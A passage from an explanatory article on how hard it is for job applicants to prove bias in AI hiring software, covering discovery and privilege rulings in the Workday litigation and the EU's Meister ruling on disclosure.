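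An applicant who suspects bias has only a rejection email. To compare the selection rates of Black and white applicants, for example, a court would need to know how many people of each race applied and how many the employer selected, and the applicant knows none of these numbers. Even with them, the applicant would have to link the disparity to the software rather than to something else in the hiring process.

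The Workday plaintiffs have run into this problem repeatedly. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order of 29 May 2026. The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, but the court found that Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the outside parties the plaintiffs had asked for the data had told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire. But Workday says the data they have obtained includes no ages, so their expert could not analyse the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

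Workday had also tested its software for bias, and the court let it keep the results private. Its lawyers had selected the data, and the purpose was to get legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered the tests. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, suggest that other companies arrange their tests the same way. Without privilege, companies might test less, because every result could end up in court. But privilege also lets a company say publicly that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people it may have harmed. A company could hardly claim privilege for an audit that the law required it to publish.

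European courts have gone a little further to help applicants. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for the same job in Germany and was rejected both times without an interview. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. If there are enough such signs, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. From December 2027, the AI Act will require designers of hiring systems to keep detailed technical records for regulators, not rejected applicants, to inspect.
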